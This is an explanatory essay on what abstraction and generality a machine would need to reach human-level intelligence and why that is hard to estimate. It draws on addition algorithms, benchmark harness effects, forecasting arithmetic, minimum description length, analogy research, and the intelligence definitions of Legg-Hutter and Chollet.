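# How much abstraction a machine needs to reach human-level intelligence, and why this is hard to estimate

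## What the question asks and why forecasts depend on it

Abstraction means representing what different cases share and leaving out what does not matter. People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about how well a machine must do this, and over how wide a range of subjects, to perform as well as a person, and their answers affect the dates they predict. If current machines already abstract well enough, ordinary improvement will bring them to human level, but if something essential is missing, forecasters must also allow time for someone to discover it.

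Addition is a simple example of the same problem. Imagine a program that stores a table with the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. With a thousand choices for each number, the table has a million entries, and the program never makes a mistake within that range. It has no entry for 1,000 + 1, so it returns nothing.

The method children learn at school has no such limit. To add 478 and 256, a child starts on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Next, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the child writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which gives 734. Every column uses the same kind of step, which takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 and produces one digit and a new carry. Only 200 such steps exist (ten digits times ten digits times two carries), so 200 facts, applied repeatedly, can replace the million entries and add numbers of any length.

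The carrying rule is an abstraction in the sense just given. It keeps what all columns have in common and drops everything else, such as how long the numbers are and what they count. Generality is the range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a system can handle. Within addition, the rule is far more general than the table, which covers one in a hundred pairs of numbers below 10,000 and one in a million pairs below a million. But a pocket calculator that runs the rule perfectly cannot solve a crossword, so a system can use a good abstraction and still have hardly any generality.

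The disputed threshold is the least abstraction and generality with which a system could perform at human level. For now, that level can mean performing as well as people on a stated range of tasks. Even for addition, the threshold depends on which sums matter and how much memory is available. A shop where no bill exceeds 999 dollars can use the table of sums. A shop with larger bills could use a larger table, but it would need 100 million entries for numbers of up to four digits and 10^20 for numbers of up to ten.

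In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition*, people add by instinct without knowing how they do it, so their engineers build calculators by typing arithmetical facts into a giant lookup table. The experts of that world have many plans for doing better, several of which are quoted in a later reply, *The world where LLMs are possible*. One plan is to store enough facts to cover what everyone knows. Others are to build a machine that learns the facts as children do, by looking at sets of apples, or one that understands language and can pick up 21 + 16 = 37 from the Web. Yudkowsky's point is that all these plans are misguided, because nobody has found the rule for addition. Yet the plan of learning from the Web is close to how engineers now build the most capable AI systems. Much of the current debate is about whether a machine that takes in enough facts can end up with the rule.

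### The systems in question

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text. It has layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this process produces increasingly abstract features. In a network for images, early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine them into faces or objects. Developers do not write these features by hand. In post-training, the second stage, they refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs, such as answers people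 prefer or sums and programs that a computer can check.

None of this requires the network to learn a rule. Weights that store many particular sums lower the prediction error, and so do weights that perform the carrying step. It is hard to tell which of the two a network has by looking inside it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for carries in Olmo 3, a fairly small model whose training stages are public. Simple detectors could read the carries from the network's internal activity. Dalton then replaced some of that activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry, which should change one digit of the answer predictably. In 64 pairs of problems, this never produced the complete answer that the carrying rule predicts, and a more flexible method did so in at most 12.5% of cases. The failure could be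 due to the tools as much as to the model. Dalton sees no consensus on whether language models reason abstractly or rely on memory and rules of thumb, and suspects a mix.

What a network learns about addition also depends on what other tasks it trains on. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers (the network design behind most current language models) that trained only on addition struggled with numbers longer than those in training. Transformers that also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as marking where the carries fall, could add longer numbers, but often only up to about the length of those examples. The extra training seems to have raised the limit on length, not removed it.

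A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube and justified every line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. In arithmetic, written steps help a model roughly as paper helps a child. Dalton found that the fully trained Olmo 3 got 6.2 percentage points more answers right with written steps than without, on the problems it finished both ways.

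An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software that connects the model to the world and controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. For this reason, NVIDIA (2026) describes the language model as only one component of an agent.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and on one of them no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game with a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it as it grew. For the later GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports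 62.7% on the whole test with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. The model had the same weights, and so the same concepts, in both cases. The higher score came from better memory, which let the model make more use of those concepts.

Memory has a similar effect on addition. The networks in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) could read from and write to an external memory, and researchers trained them on step-by-step demonstrations of long addition with five-digit numbers. Two of the designs then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that worked on an unlimited grid, using only 250 demonstrations of decimal addition with numbers of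 at most three digits. These networks reached the test's limit of 5,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of nines takes about 50 million steps, and the successful networks got every step right. Papazov and colleagues report that in earlier work, ordinary transformers managed only about two to seven times the length they trained on, even with a good deal of special help. In both studies, however, the researchers wrote the procedure that their networks imitated.

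A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difference an "evaluation gap". It attributes part of the gap to outdated or overly narrow tests, and to test questions that appeared in the models' training data.

A more basic difficulty is that a benchmark of sums below 1,000 cannot distinguish the addition table from the rule. Both score 100%, and adding more sums of the same size changes nothing. Papazov and colleagues built a false rule for binary addition that copies every step of the true one on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It is only slightly more complicated than the true rule, with 14 internal states against 11. They also proved that no general procedure can take two such rules and calculate how long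 a test must be for agreement up to that length to guarantee agreement on all longer numbers. In practice, though, five of the six training set-ups for binary addition in which the network had room for the false rule still produced networks that passed the test at 5,000 digits. They leave open why training tends to produce the true rule.

### How an assumed requirement changes a forecast

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI. One is to measure how fast the abilities of past systems changed and extend the trend. The other is to reason from what a task demands, using evidence such as the resources of the human brain, the amount of training data in a field and how hard it is to check whether an answer is right.

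The first method is easy to carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 21 months. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, extended the same trend to predict that AI would complete a full day's intellectual work half the time in early 2027. The speaker found this fairly compelling for anyone who believes in straight lines on such plots. Extending the line assumes that long tasks require nothing that the systems now doing shorter ones lack. Recent history somewhat supports that assumption. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 people complained that a model could not reliably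 add four-digit numbers. In 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

A forecaster who starts from what the task demands may conclude that the trend line will stop short of human-level intelligence, however steep it is. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Present training aims at a low average error on cases like those in the training data, but deduction has to be right on every well-formed input, so its worst-case error is what matters. The addition table is perfect on average as long as the numbers stay below 1,000, but it fails completely by the worst-case measure because it can't add larger numbers. They conclude that researchers must train models for a different goal. Much of their evidence consists of failures on easy reasoning problems. They grant that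 newer models often fix the failures people report, but they doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, because people have so far kept finding new problems of the same kind.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose the trend reaches human level in four years if nothing is missing. If something is missing, suppose researchers have a 7% chance of finding it each year and then need three years to build it into a working system. A forecaster who is sure that nothing is missing says four years. One who is sure that something is missing gives a median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, of about twelve and a half. In between, the median moves unevenly:

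| Confidence that an ingredient is missing | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4 years |
| 60% | 5.5 years |
| 80% | 9.5 years |
| 100% | 12.5 years |

Two people can therefore agree about every existing system and still make forecasts that differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* describes two researchers on the same team whose timelines for major milestones differ by a factor of two or three, though they disagree about more than abstraction.

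Someone can believe that an ingredient is missing and still expect human-level AI soon. If the yearly chance of finding it is 30% instead of 7%, the figure in the last row of the table falls to just under five years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects something like this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation hosted by Patel. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that limits such as their need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Ege Erdil, the other guest, thinks there is too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop to bet on it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back at work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

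There are three main positions on what human-level intelligence requires. One is that a machine needs a separate mechanism for forming abstractions, which training on prediction does not provide. Another is that training on enough varied material produces the abstraction a machine needs. The third is that other resources, such as stored knowledge, search and outside tools, can replace abstraction, just as a larger table of sums can replace the carrying rule in addition. A forecaster who accepts this third position has to estimate how fast those resources will get cheaper.

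## What abstraction means and whether it comes in amounts

Forecasters who ask how much abstraction a machine has are treating abstraction as a quantity. But in the research they draw on, the word has at least five senses: leaving out detail, seeing the same relations in different things, stating a rule with variables, finding a shorter description, and building new concepts out of earlier ones. The carrying rule for addition fits all five. It ignores how long the numbers are and treats every column as a case of the same relation between digits. It has variables for the two digits and the carry, it replaces a million stored sums with 200 steps, and it can be used as one part of long multiplication. Most examples don't fit every sense, so it matters which one a forecaster has in mind.

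### Leaving out detail

A child who calls both a poodle and a mastiff "dog" ignores their size and coat. We can measure how much a system ignores by comparing the information it receives with the information it keeps. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so it takes about 10 bits to pick out a number from 0 to 999. A system that records only whether the number is odd or even keeps one of those 10 bits.

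Researchers estimate how much the activity in one layer of a neural network reveals about the picture or text that went in. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in this measure that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found. A network that has memorised the right answer for each training example can still seem to have discarded nearly everything else, because only the answer remains in the layer. The fix is to add a measure of how much the trained network depends on the particular examples it saw.

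Even after the repair, the number of bits doesn't show whether the system dropped the right detail. A fruit seller keeps one bit per peach whether he records if it is soft or if its weight in grams is odd.

### Seeing the same relations in different things

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposes a theory of which details people drop when they understand an analogy. The theory describes a situation in terms of objects, their attributes, which concern one object (the sun is yellow), and their relations, which concern two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). To understand that an atom is like the solar system, a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, drops attributes such as the sun's color, and applies the relations to the atom, so that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

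Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Higher-order relations, which are statements about other statements, connect the system. An example is that the attraction *causes* the revolving. Mass is part of this system, because if the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it, but temperature is not. Overall resemblance matters little. For example, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

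This gives a rough scale. Our solar system matches another solar system on both attributes and relations, but it matches the atom mainly on relations. A central force system has hardly any attributes to drop, so Gentner calls "the hydrogen atom is a central force system" an abstraction. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine uses the theory to score comparisons. Mitchell (2021) explains in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that the program pairs relations that have the same name, pairs the objects that fill the same roles in them, and assembles the largest consistent sets of pairs. Deeply nested structures score higher. Lovett and colleagues built a larger system around the program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns.

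Mitchell objects that much of the abstraction has already happened before the engine starts. In the Raven's system, people had divided the images into objects and programmers had supplied the list of possible relations, so the score reflects their choices as well as the machine's ability. Outside a test, someone still has to decide what the objects and relations are, and those decisions affect whether the engine finds a match. For example, Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. If a programmer records the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things (the bridge and the land on either side) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two, the engine can't match them. The engine's designers have published counterarguments, and some versions can revise a description when the match is poor, but Mitchell finds that these versions still rely almost entirely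 on another module to build the descriptions.

Douglas Hofstadter, who taught Mitchell, holds that people describe and compare situations in a single process. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter (1984) treats analogy as the driving force behind all thinking, including perception. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, retells his example of the letter A. People recognise an A in typefaces they have never seen, yet no single feature reliably identifies one, not even the crossbar. On this view, a fair test of abstraction would give the system raw situations and measure how different two cases can look before it stops noticing what they share. People would fall well short of a perfect score. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports experiments in which people often failed to recall a useful earlier case, apparently because recall tends to depend on surface features,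 though other researchers later disputed these findings.

### Stating a rule with variables

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, uses addition to explain abstraction in programming terms. The slides for *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (Chollet, 2023) start with functions that take no input and each return the answer to one sum, such as 2 + 2 or 2 + 3. The next function takes a number x and looks up 2 + x in a list. Chollet already counts this as abstraction because one function handles many values of x, but the function fails wherever the list has a gap or a mistake.

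The last function stores no sums and adds two numbers in binary. One operation adds each column while ignoring the carries, and another finds the carries and moves them one place to the left. The function repeats both operations on the results until no carries remain. For 2 + 3, or 10 + 11 in binary, the first round gives 01 for the columns and 100 for the carries. The second round gives 101, which is 5, and no carries.

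Counting variables would be a poor way to measure abstraction here, because the lookup function has a variable too. The functions differ in the range of inputs for which they return the right answer, which Chollet calls the operational area. A test can only sample that range. For example, the false rule for binary addition that Papazov and colleagues built would pass any test that stopped at three digits.

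### Finding a shorter description

A rule can also save space. The minimum description length principle, a standard idea in statistics, scores a rule by the number of bits it takes to write down the rule and then everything the rule fails to settle:

total length = L(rule) + L(data given rule)

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines L(rule) as the length in bits of the rule's description, and L(data given rule) as the length in bits of the data when encoded with the help of the rule. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two lengths.

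Suppose a street has houses numbered 1 to 1,000, and a surveyor wants to tell a colleague, who already has the numbers, which side each house is on. A plain list takes one bit per house, or 1,000 bits. But nearly all the even numbers are on one side and nearly all the odd numbers are on the other. In a common programming language, that rule takes three characters: n%2, the remainder after dividing n by 2. With a fourth character to mark the end, at 8 bits per character, L(rule) is 32 bits.

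Ten houses break the rule. The surveyor has to state the number of exceptions, which takes 10 bits because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 numbers, and then identify the houses. Identifying d items out of m takes log₂ of the number of possible choices. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* also includes this term. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten houses from 1,000, so identifying them takes 78 bits. L(data given rule) is therefore 88 bits and the total is 120, about an eighth of the length of the list. If 500 houses broke the rule, identifying them would take 995 bits, and the list would be shorter than the rule plus its exceptions.

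The formula also determines how much detail the rule should include. If houses 401 to 500 all stand on the odd side and four houses elsewhere are exceptions, the short rule has 54 exceptions and a total of 341 bits. A clause covering the row of houses adds 13 characters, or 104 bits, but leaves only the four exceptions, so the total drops to 182 bits. If the row were just 12 houses long, the clause would add 104 bits and save only 42, so listing those houses individually would be better.

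All these totals depend on the language used, so a rule has no fixed number of bits on its own. In a language with no symbol for remainders, the rule might need 200 characters and give a larger total than the list. With a million houses, the extra characters would hardly matter, because the surveyor writes the rule only once.

For neural networks, the rule is a large set of weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines a function's description length as the length of the shortest description that produces it. Because the shortest description is hard to find, Yang and colleagues instead measure the bits needed to encode labels while a network learns. They train the network on a small block of labelled images, have it predict the labels in the next block, add that block to the training data,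 and repeat. A correct label takes 1 bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the probability was one eighth. From the total, they subtract the bits that the finished network needs for the same labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the weights.

Across 540 image-recognition networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Part of this strong correlation comes from the method. Each block consists of images the network has not yet trained on, so a network that generalises badly scores high on the measure almost by definition.

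### Building new concepts out of earlier ones

Multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. Someone who has the earlier concept can define the later one in a few words. Chollet's slides outline how a machine might also build new concepts from earlier ones. It would solve many problems by trying combinations of basic operations, look for parts that recur in the solutions, turn each into a named function, and keep those functions for future problems. Reusing a function can make the solutions much shorter. If ten solutions share a part that takes 100 bits to write, writing it out each time takes 1,000 bits. Defining it once and using an 8-bit name in each solution takes 180.

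One could measure this ability by giving a system a long series of problems and counting how many levels of concepts it adds to the ones it started with. As a check, one could give the later problems to a copy of the system that had skipped the earlier ones. If the new concepts are useful, the copy should need longer solutions or more attempts.

Copycat, Hofstadter and Mitchell's program for solving analogy problems, shows that a system can have one kind of abstraction without another. It found relations shared by strings of letters that looked different. But according to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, nobody knew how it could form concepts beyond those its programmers had given it.

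### Comparing by distance and comparing by structure

Chollet's textbook Deep Learning with Python also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction, each produced by a different way of deciding that things belong together. This distinction cuts across these five senses.

Value-centric abstraction relies on distance, a measure of how alike two things are. Someone who keeps finding beetles in the garden gradually forms a few prototypes, each an average of many similar beetles, and groups each new beetle with the nearest prototype. Program-centric abstraction instead requires an exact match in structure. A programmer who sees that two functions perform the same steps on different inputs replaces both with one general function, regardless of how similar they look on the page. Averaging needs many examples to be reliable, while an exact match can work with as few as two.

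Each kind suits different problems. A sorting program takes a few lines and works on lists of any length, whereas a neural network trained to sort five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. A neural network is better suited to recognising handwritten digits. Chollet guesses that thousands of lines of hand-written code might recognise 90% of them, and a trained network does better with far less effort.

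According to the textbook, the two kinds of abstraction form a spectrum, since a smooth curve with enough coefficients can pass through any set of separate points, and a digital computer does its continuous arithmetic with ones and zeros. Yet the textbook also describes deep learning as almost unable to produce the program-centric kind. Much of the case for a separate mechanism depends on this premise.

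### Cases that separate the senses

Hofstadter designed a set of letter puzzles to study analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Nearly everyone answers ijl, having replaced the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. If the string is xyz, that rule breaks down, because nothing comes after z. Mitchell lists several answers that people give:

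| Answer | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| xya | After z, the alphabet starts again at a |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xyy | If z has no successor, use its predecessor |
| xy | Replace z with nothing |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with its predecessor |

Most people say xya, which Copycat's designers ruled out by making its alphabet end at z. The answer wyz strikes many people as an insight once they see it. The string abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so they are mirror images. The a corresponds to z and the c to x, so right becomes left and successor becomes predecessor. Mitchell uses the term "conceptual slippage" for replacing one concept with a related one under pressure from the situation.

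These answers rank differently under each sense of abstraction. If abstraction means shared relations, wyz ranks highest, because it preserves the whole pattern of how abc relates to the alphabet. If it means the range of inputs covered, the rule behind xyd ranks above the successor rule, because it works on every string, including those that end in z. If it means leaving out detail, abd ranks highest, because the rule "replace any string with abd" ignores xyz completely, though hardly anyone gives that answer. Description length gives no fixed order, because it depends on the language the rules are written in. If the language has a word for "opposite", the wyz rule is the ordinary rule plus one word. Otherwise it needs several separate changes.

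Hofstadter planned to give each concept in the Copycat program a number for its "semanticity", roughly its degree of abstractness. Individual letters would be near the bottom, "successor" higher up, and "first" and "last" higher still. A description would score well if it was short and used concepts with high values, so "the rightmost letter" would beat "the third element". But Hofstadter assigned the values by judgement, so they were settings rather than measurements, and he expected that changing them would give the program a different cognitive style. He also argued that no single fixed rule picks the best answer to every puzzle, so the most abstract description would not always win.

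Compression is another hard case, because a short description may not help with new cases. If someone runs the table of sums from 0 to 999 through an ordinary file compressor, the file shrinks a good deal because the same strings of digits keep recurring. The compressed file is a short description in the full technical sense, but unpacking it returns only the original million sums, which don't include 1,000 + 1. The surveyor's record contains some compression that helps with new cases and some that doesn't. For a new house at number 1,001, n%2 gives a sensible guess, but the 88 bits about exceptions don't help. A short total is therefore only indirect evidence of a useful abstraction. It matters how much of the saving comes from a part that applies to cases outside the data.

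Different senses of abstraction can also rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Chollet's sorting program and a network that recognises handwritten digits are an example. The network receives an image of 28 by 28 pixels (6,272 bits) and returns one of ten digits (about 3.3 bits). The sorting program receives, say, five different numbers below 1,000 (about 50 bits) and loses only their original order (about 7 bits). The network is therefore far more abstract if abstraction is measured by how much detail is left out.

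Description length reverses the order. A sorting program of 150 characters takes 1,200 bits, while a modest network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 320,000. Some of the network's bits are surely redundant, but Chollet's guess about hand-written code suggests that no very short program could replace it. The sorting program also has the wider range, since it handles lists of any length, while the network is reliable only on images that resemble its training data. Which of the two is more abstract depends on which sense of the word we choose, and learning more about the systems would not settle it. Averaging the measures would still require a choice, because we would have to decide how much each one counts.

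### Whether the senses go together in practice

A forecaster could fairly reply that a sorting program and a digit recogniser are too narrow to prove much. Among systems that handle many subjects, those with more of one kind of abstraction may also have more of the others. It would then be reasonable to speak of more or less abstraction without saying which kind.

Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, point out that a language model with unlimited memory could store everything as a lookup table. A real model has a limited number of weights, so it has to represent new skills using pieces of old ones, which makes it generalise a little. If that is right, pressure for short descriptions also encourages reuse and a wider range. Gentner's theory connects two other senses of abstraction. An analogy gradually turns into a general rule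 as the objects being compared lose their particular features and become more like variables.

Yang and colleagues also found a mathematical connection between description length and the measure of how much detail a network leaves out. That measure is corrected by accounting for how much the network depends on its training examples, and this dependence can't exceed the description length of the network's weights. A network whose weights have a short description must therefore do well on that part of the measure, but the bound doesn't cover the rest.

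Yang and colleagues' experiments on images also support this. Ranking the networks by the cost of learning gave a similar order to ranking them by the generalisation gap, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. An earlier study using the same range of designs found a correlation of 0.85 between the generalisation gap and the information that the layers kept about the input. If both figures came from the same networks, the correlation between the two measures would have to be at least about 0.5. But the networks are all of one general type and do one kind of task, and Yang and colleagues leave language models for future work.

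A broader test would measure all five senses on many systems with different designs. The systems would need to be similar in size and training, because larger models tend to do better at most things, which alone could make unrelated abilities appear linked. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) is a partial model for such a study. It compared video-generating systems on five groups of abilities, including abstraction, and found that some abilities depended on each other while others traded off. But it treated abstraction as a single ability, so its results can't show whether systems that are strong in one sense of abstraction tend to be strong in the others.

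Training experiments would be more convincing than correlations. For instance, researchers could train a system only to find shorter descriptions, then check whether it had also become better at unfamiliar analogies and at building concepts. If gains in one sense of abstraction regularly carried over to the others, a single threshold would make sense. Otherwise, each sense would have its own threshold, and a machine could pass some while falling well short of the rest.

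## What generality means and what counts as human level

No system can handle every task, and two systems can each succeed where the other fails. To decide which is more general, we need to know which tasks count and how much each one matters. Two formal definitions of intelligence specify both, but only one would count a large enough store of answers as intelligent.

### Performance in every computable environment

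Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. Their formula adds up the agent's results in all environments:

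Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

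The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, because each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in only the first environment therefore scores about 100 times as much as a specialist that earns the full reward in only the second.

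For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Most environments have some regularity that it can exploit, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess. But the program misses easy patterns. In one game, it earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", but it never learns this because its table leaves out its own previous action.

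Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Like any description length, K(μ) depends on the programming language, and ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

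A further problem for forecasters is that nobody knows what a person would score under Legg and Hutter's definition. It can be used to rank simple agents, but not to locate human level. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

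Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. With the symbols slightly simplified, the formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

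I is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, and T is one of those tasks. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to θ.

The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the part of that solution the system has before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training. GD, for generalization difficulty, is the part of the solution found in neither the starting system nor the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

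Suppose the solution is 100 bits long, the system starts with 20 of them (P = 0.2), and the generalization difficulty is 0.3. If a fast learner needs 50 bits of experience (E = 0.5), its fraction is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.43. A slow learner that needs the same information twice has E = 1 and a fraction of 0.25. If the developers build in the whole solution, the generalization difficulty is zero, so the system scores zero on this task even if it performs perfectly.

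Chollet uses three points on a line to show that the shortest program that fits the training data can fail on a new case. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. With a different third point, the short rule could have done better, so the example shows only that a good summary of past cases may leave out something that a later case requires.

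Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the tasks that people face, so people are the standard by definition.

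Legg and Hutter explain why definitions of intelligence differ using the example of a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less than an adult. The child might score higher on Chollet's measure, even though the adult would be more useful to an employer. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to Chollet's definition but expresses doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence.

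### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some people argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning and search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a string of three ones and zeros and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. Whatever the first two digits are, the third is 0 in one string and 1 in another, so any fixed rule, such as "repeat the second digit" or "switch to the other digit", gets exactly four of the eight right.

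Suppose 000 and 111 each occur three times as often as each of the other strings. Repeating the last digit is then right two thirds of the time, and switching is right one third. The theorems therefore show that a learner has to make assumptions about its problems, but not that those assumptions must be narrow. Chollet points out that the tasks we meet in our universe are far from evenly spread over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter's weights are also uneven, so one agent can outscore another across all their environments.

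### Telling generality and abstraction apart

A program that proves theorems about triangles can use variables for the sides and angles, so one proof covers infinitely many triangles. Its reasoning is abstract in several senses, but the program can't summarise a letter or plan a journey.

A system could store the answer to every question that a company's customers, lawyers and engineers asked last year. It could then answer familiar questions in any of these fields, so it would be general over known tasks, although it would contain no rule connecting one answer to another. If a new law changed a fact behind a thousand answers, someone would have to correct each one.

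The two formal definitions give such a store very different scores. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights of all environments add up to a finite total, so a limited number of environments carries nearly all the weight. The total reward in each environment is also limited, so rewards after some point hardly affect the score. A large enough table, listing a good action for every possible history up to that point, could therefore come as close as we like to the highest possible score. The table would be far too large to build, but the definition requires no abstraction. By Chollet's measure, the same table would score almost nothing, because its developers put the solutions there in advance.

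### Whether general intelligence comes in degrees

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the ability to create explanations is all-or-nothing, by analogy with computers. Early calculating machines could each do only certain calculations. Once a machine can follow any stored program and choose its next step based on earlier results, it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. For example, a phone with enough memory could eventually complete any computation that a supercomputer can.

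Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump. He calls them "universal explainers" because they can guess at explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones, and in his view no explanation is out of reach for a mind that can do this. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and one that lacks it does not get closer by improving at particular tasks. If he is right, we can't tell from rising test scores how far away the jump is.

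Mathematicians have proved that universal computers can run each other's programs, but nobody has proved anything similar about finding explanations, which is one weakness of the analogy. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, note that if computing any computable function were enough for general intelligence, a laptop would have it. Deutsch would agree that this isn't enough, because the laptop still needs the right program. But then we can infer little from the hardware's universality about whether some versions of that program are better than others.

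Even a universal ability can be uselessly slow. A program that tries every possible string of bits will eventually find any rule that can be written as a program and checked against examples, but so slowly that it would fail almost any test we gave it. For a rule 100 bits long, it might have to try 2^100 strings, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion strings a second.

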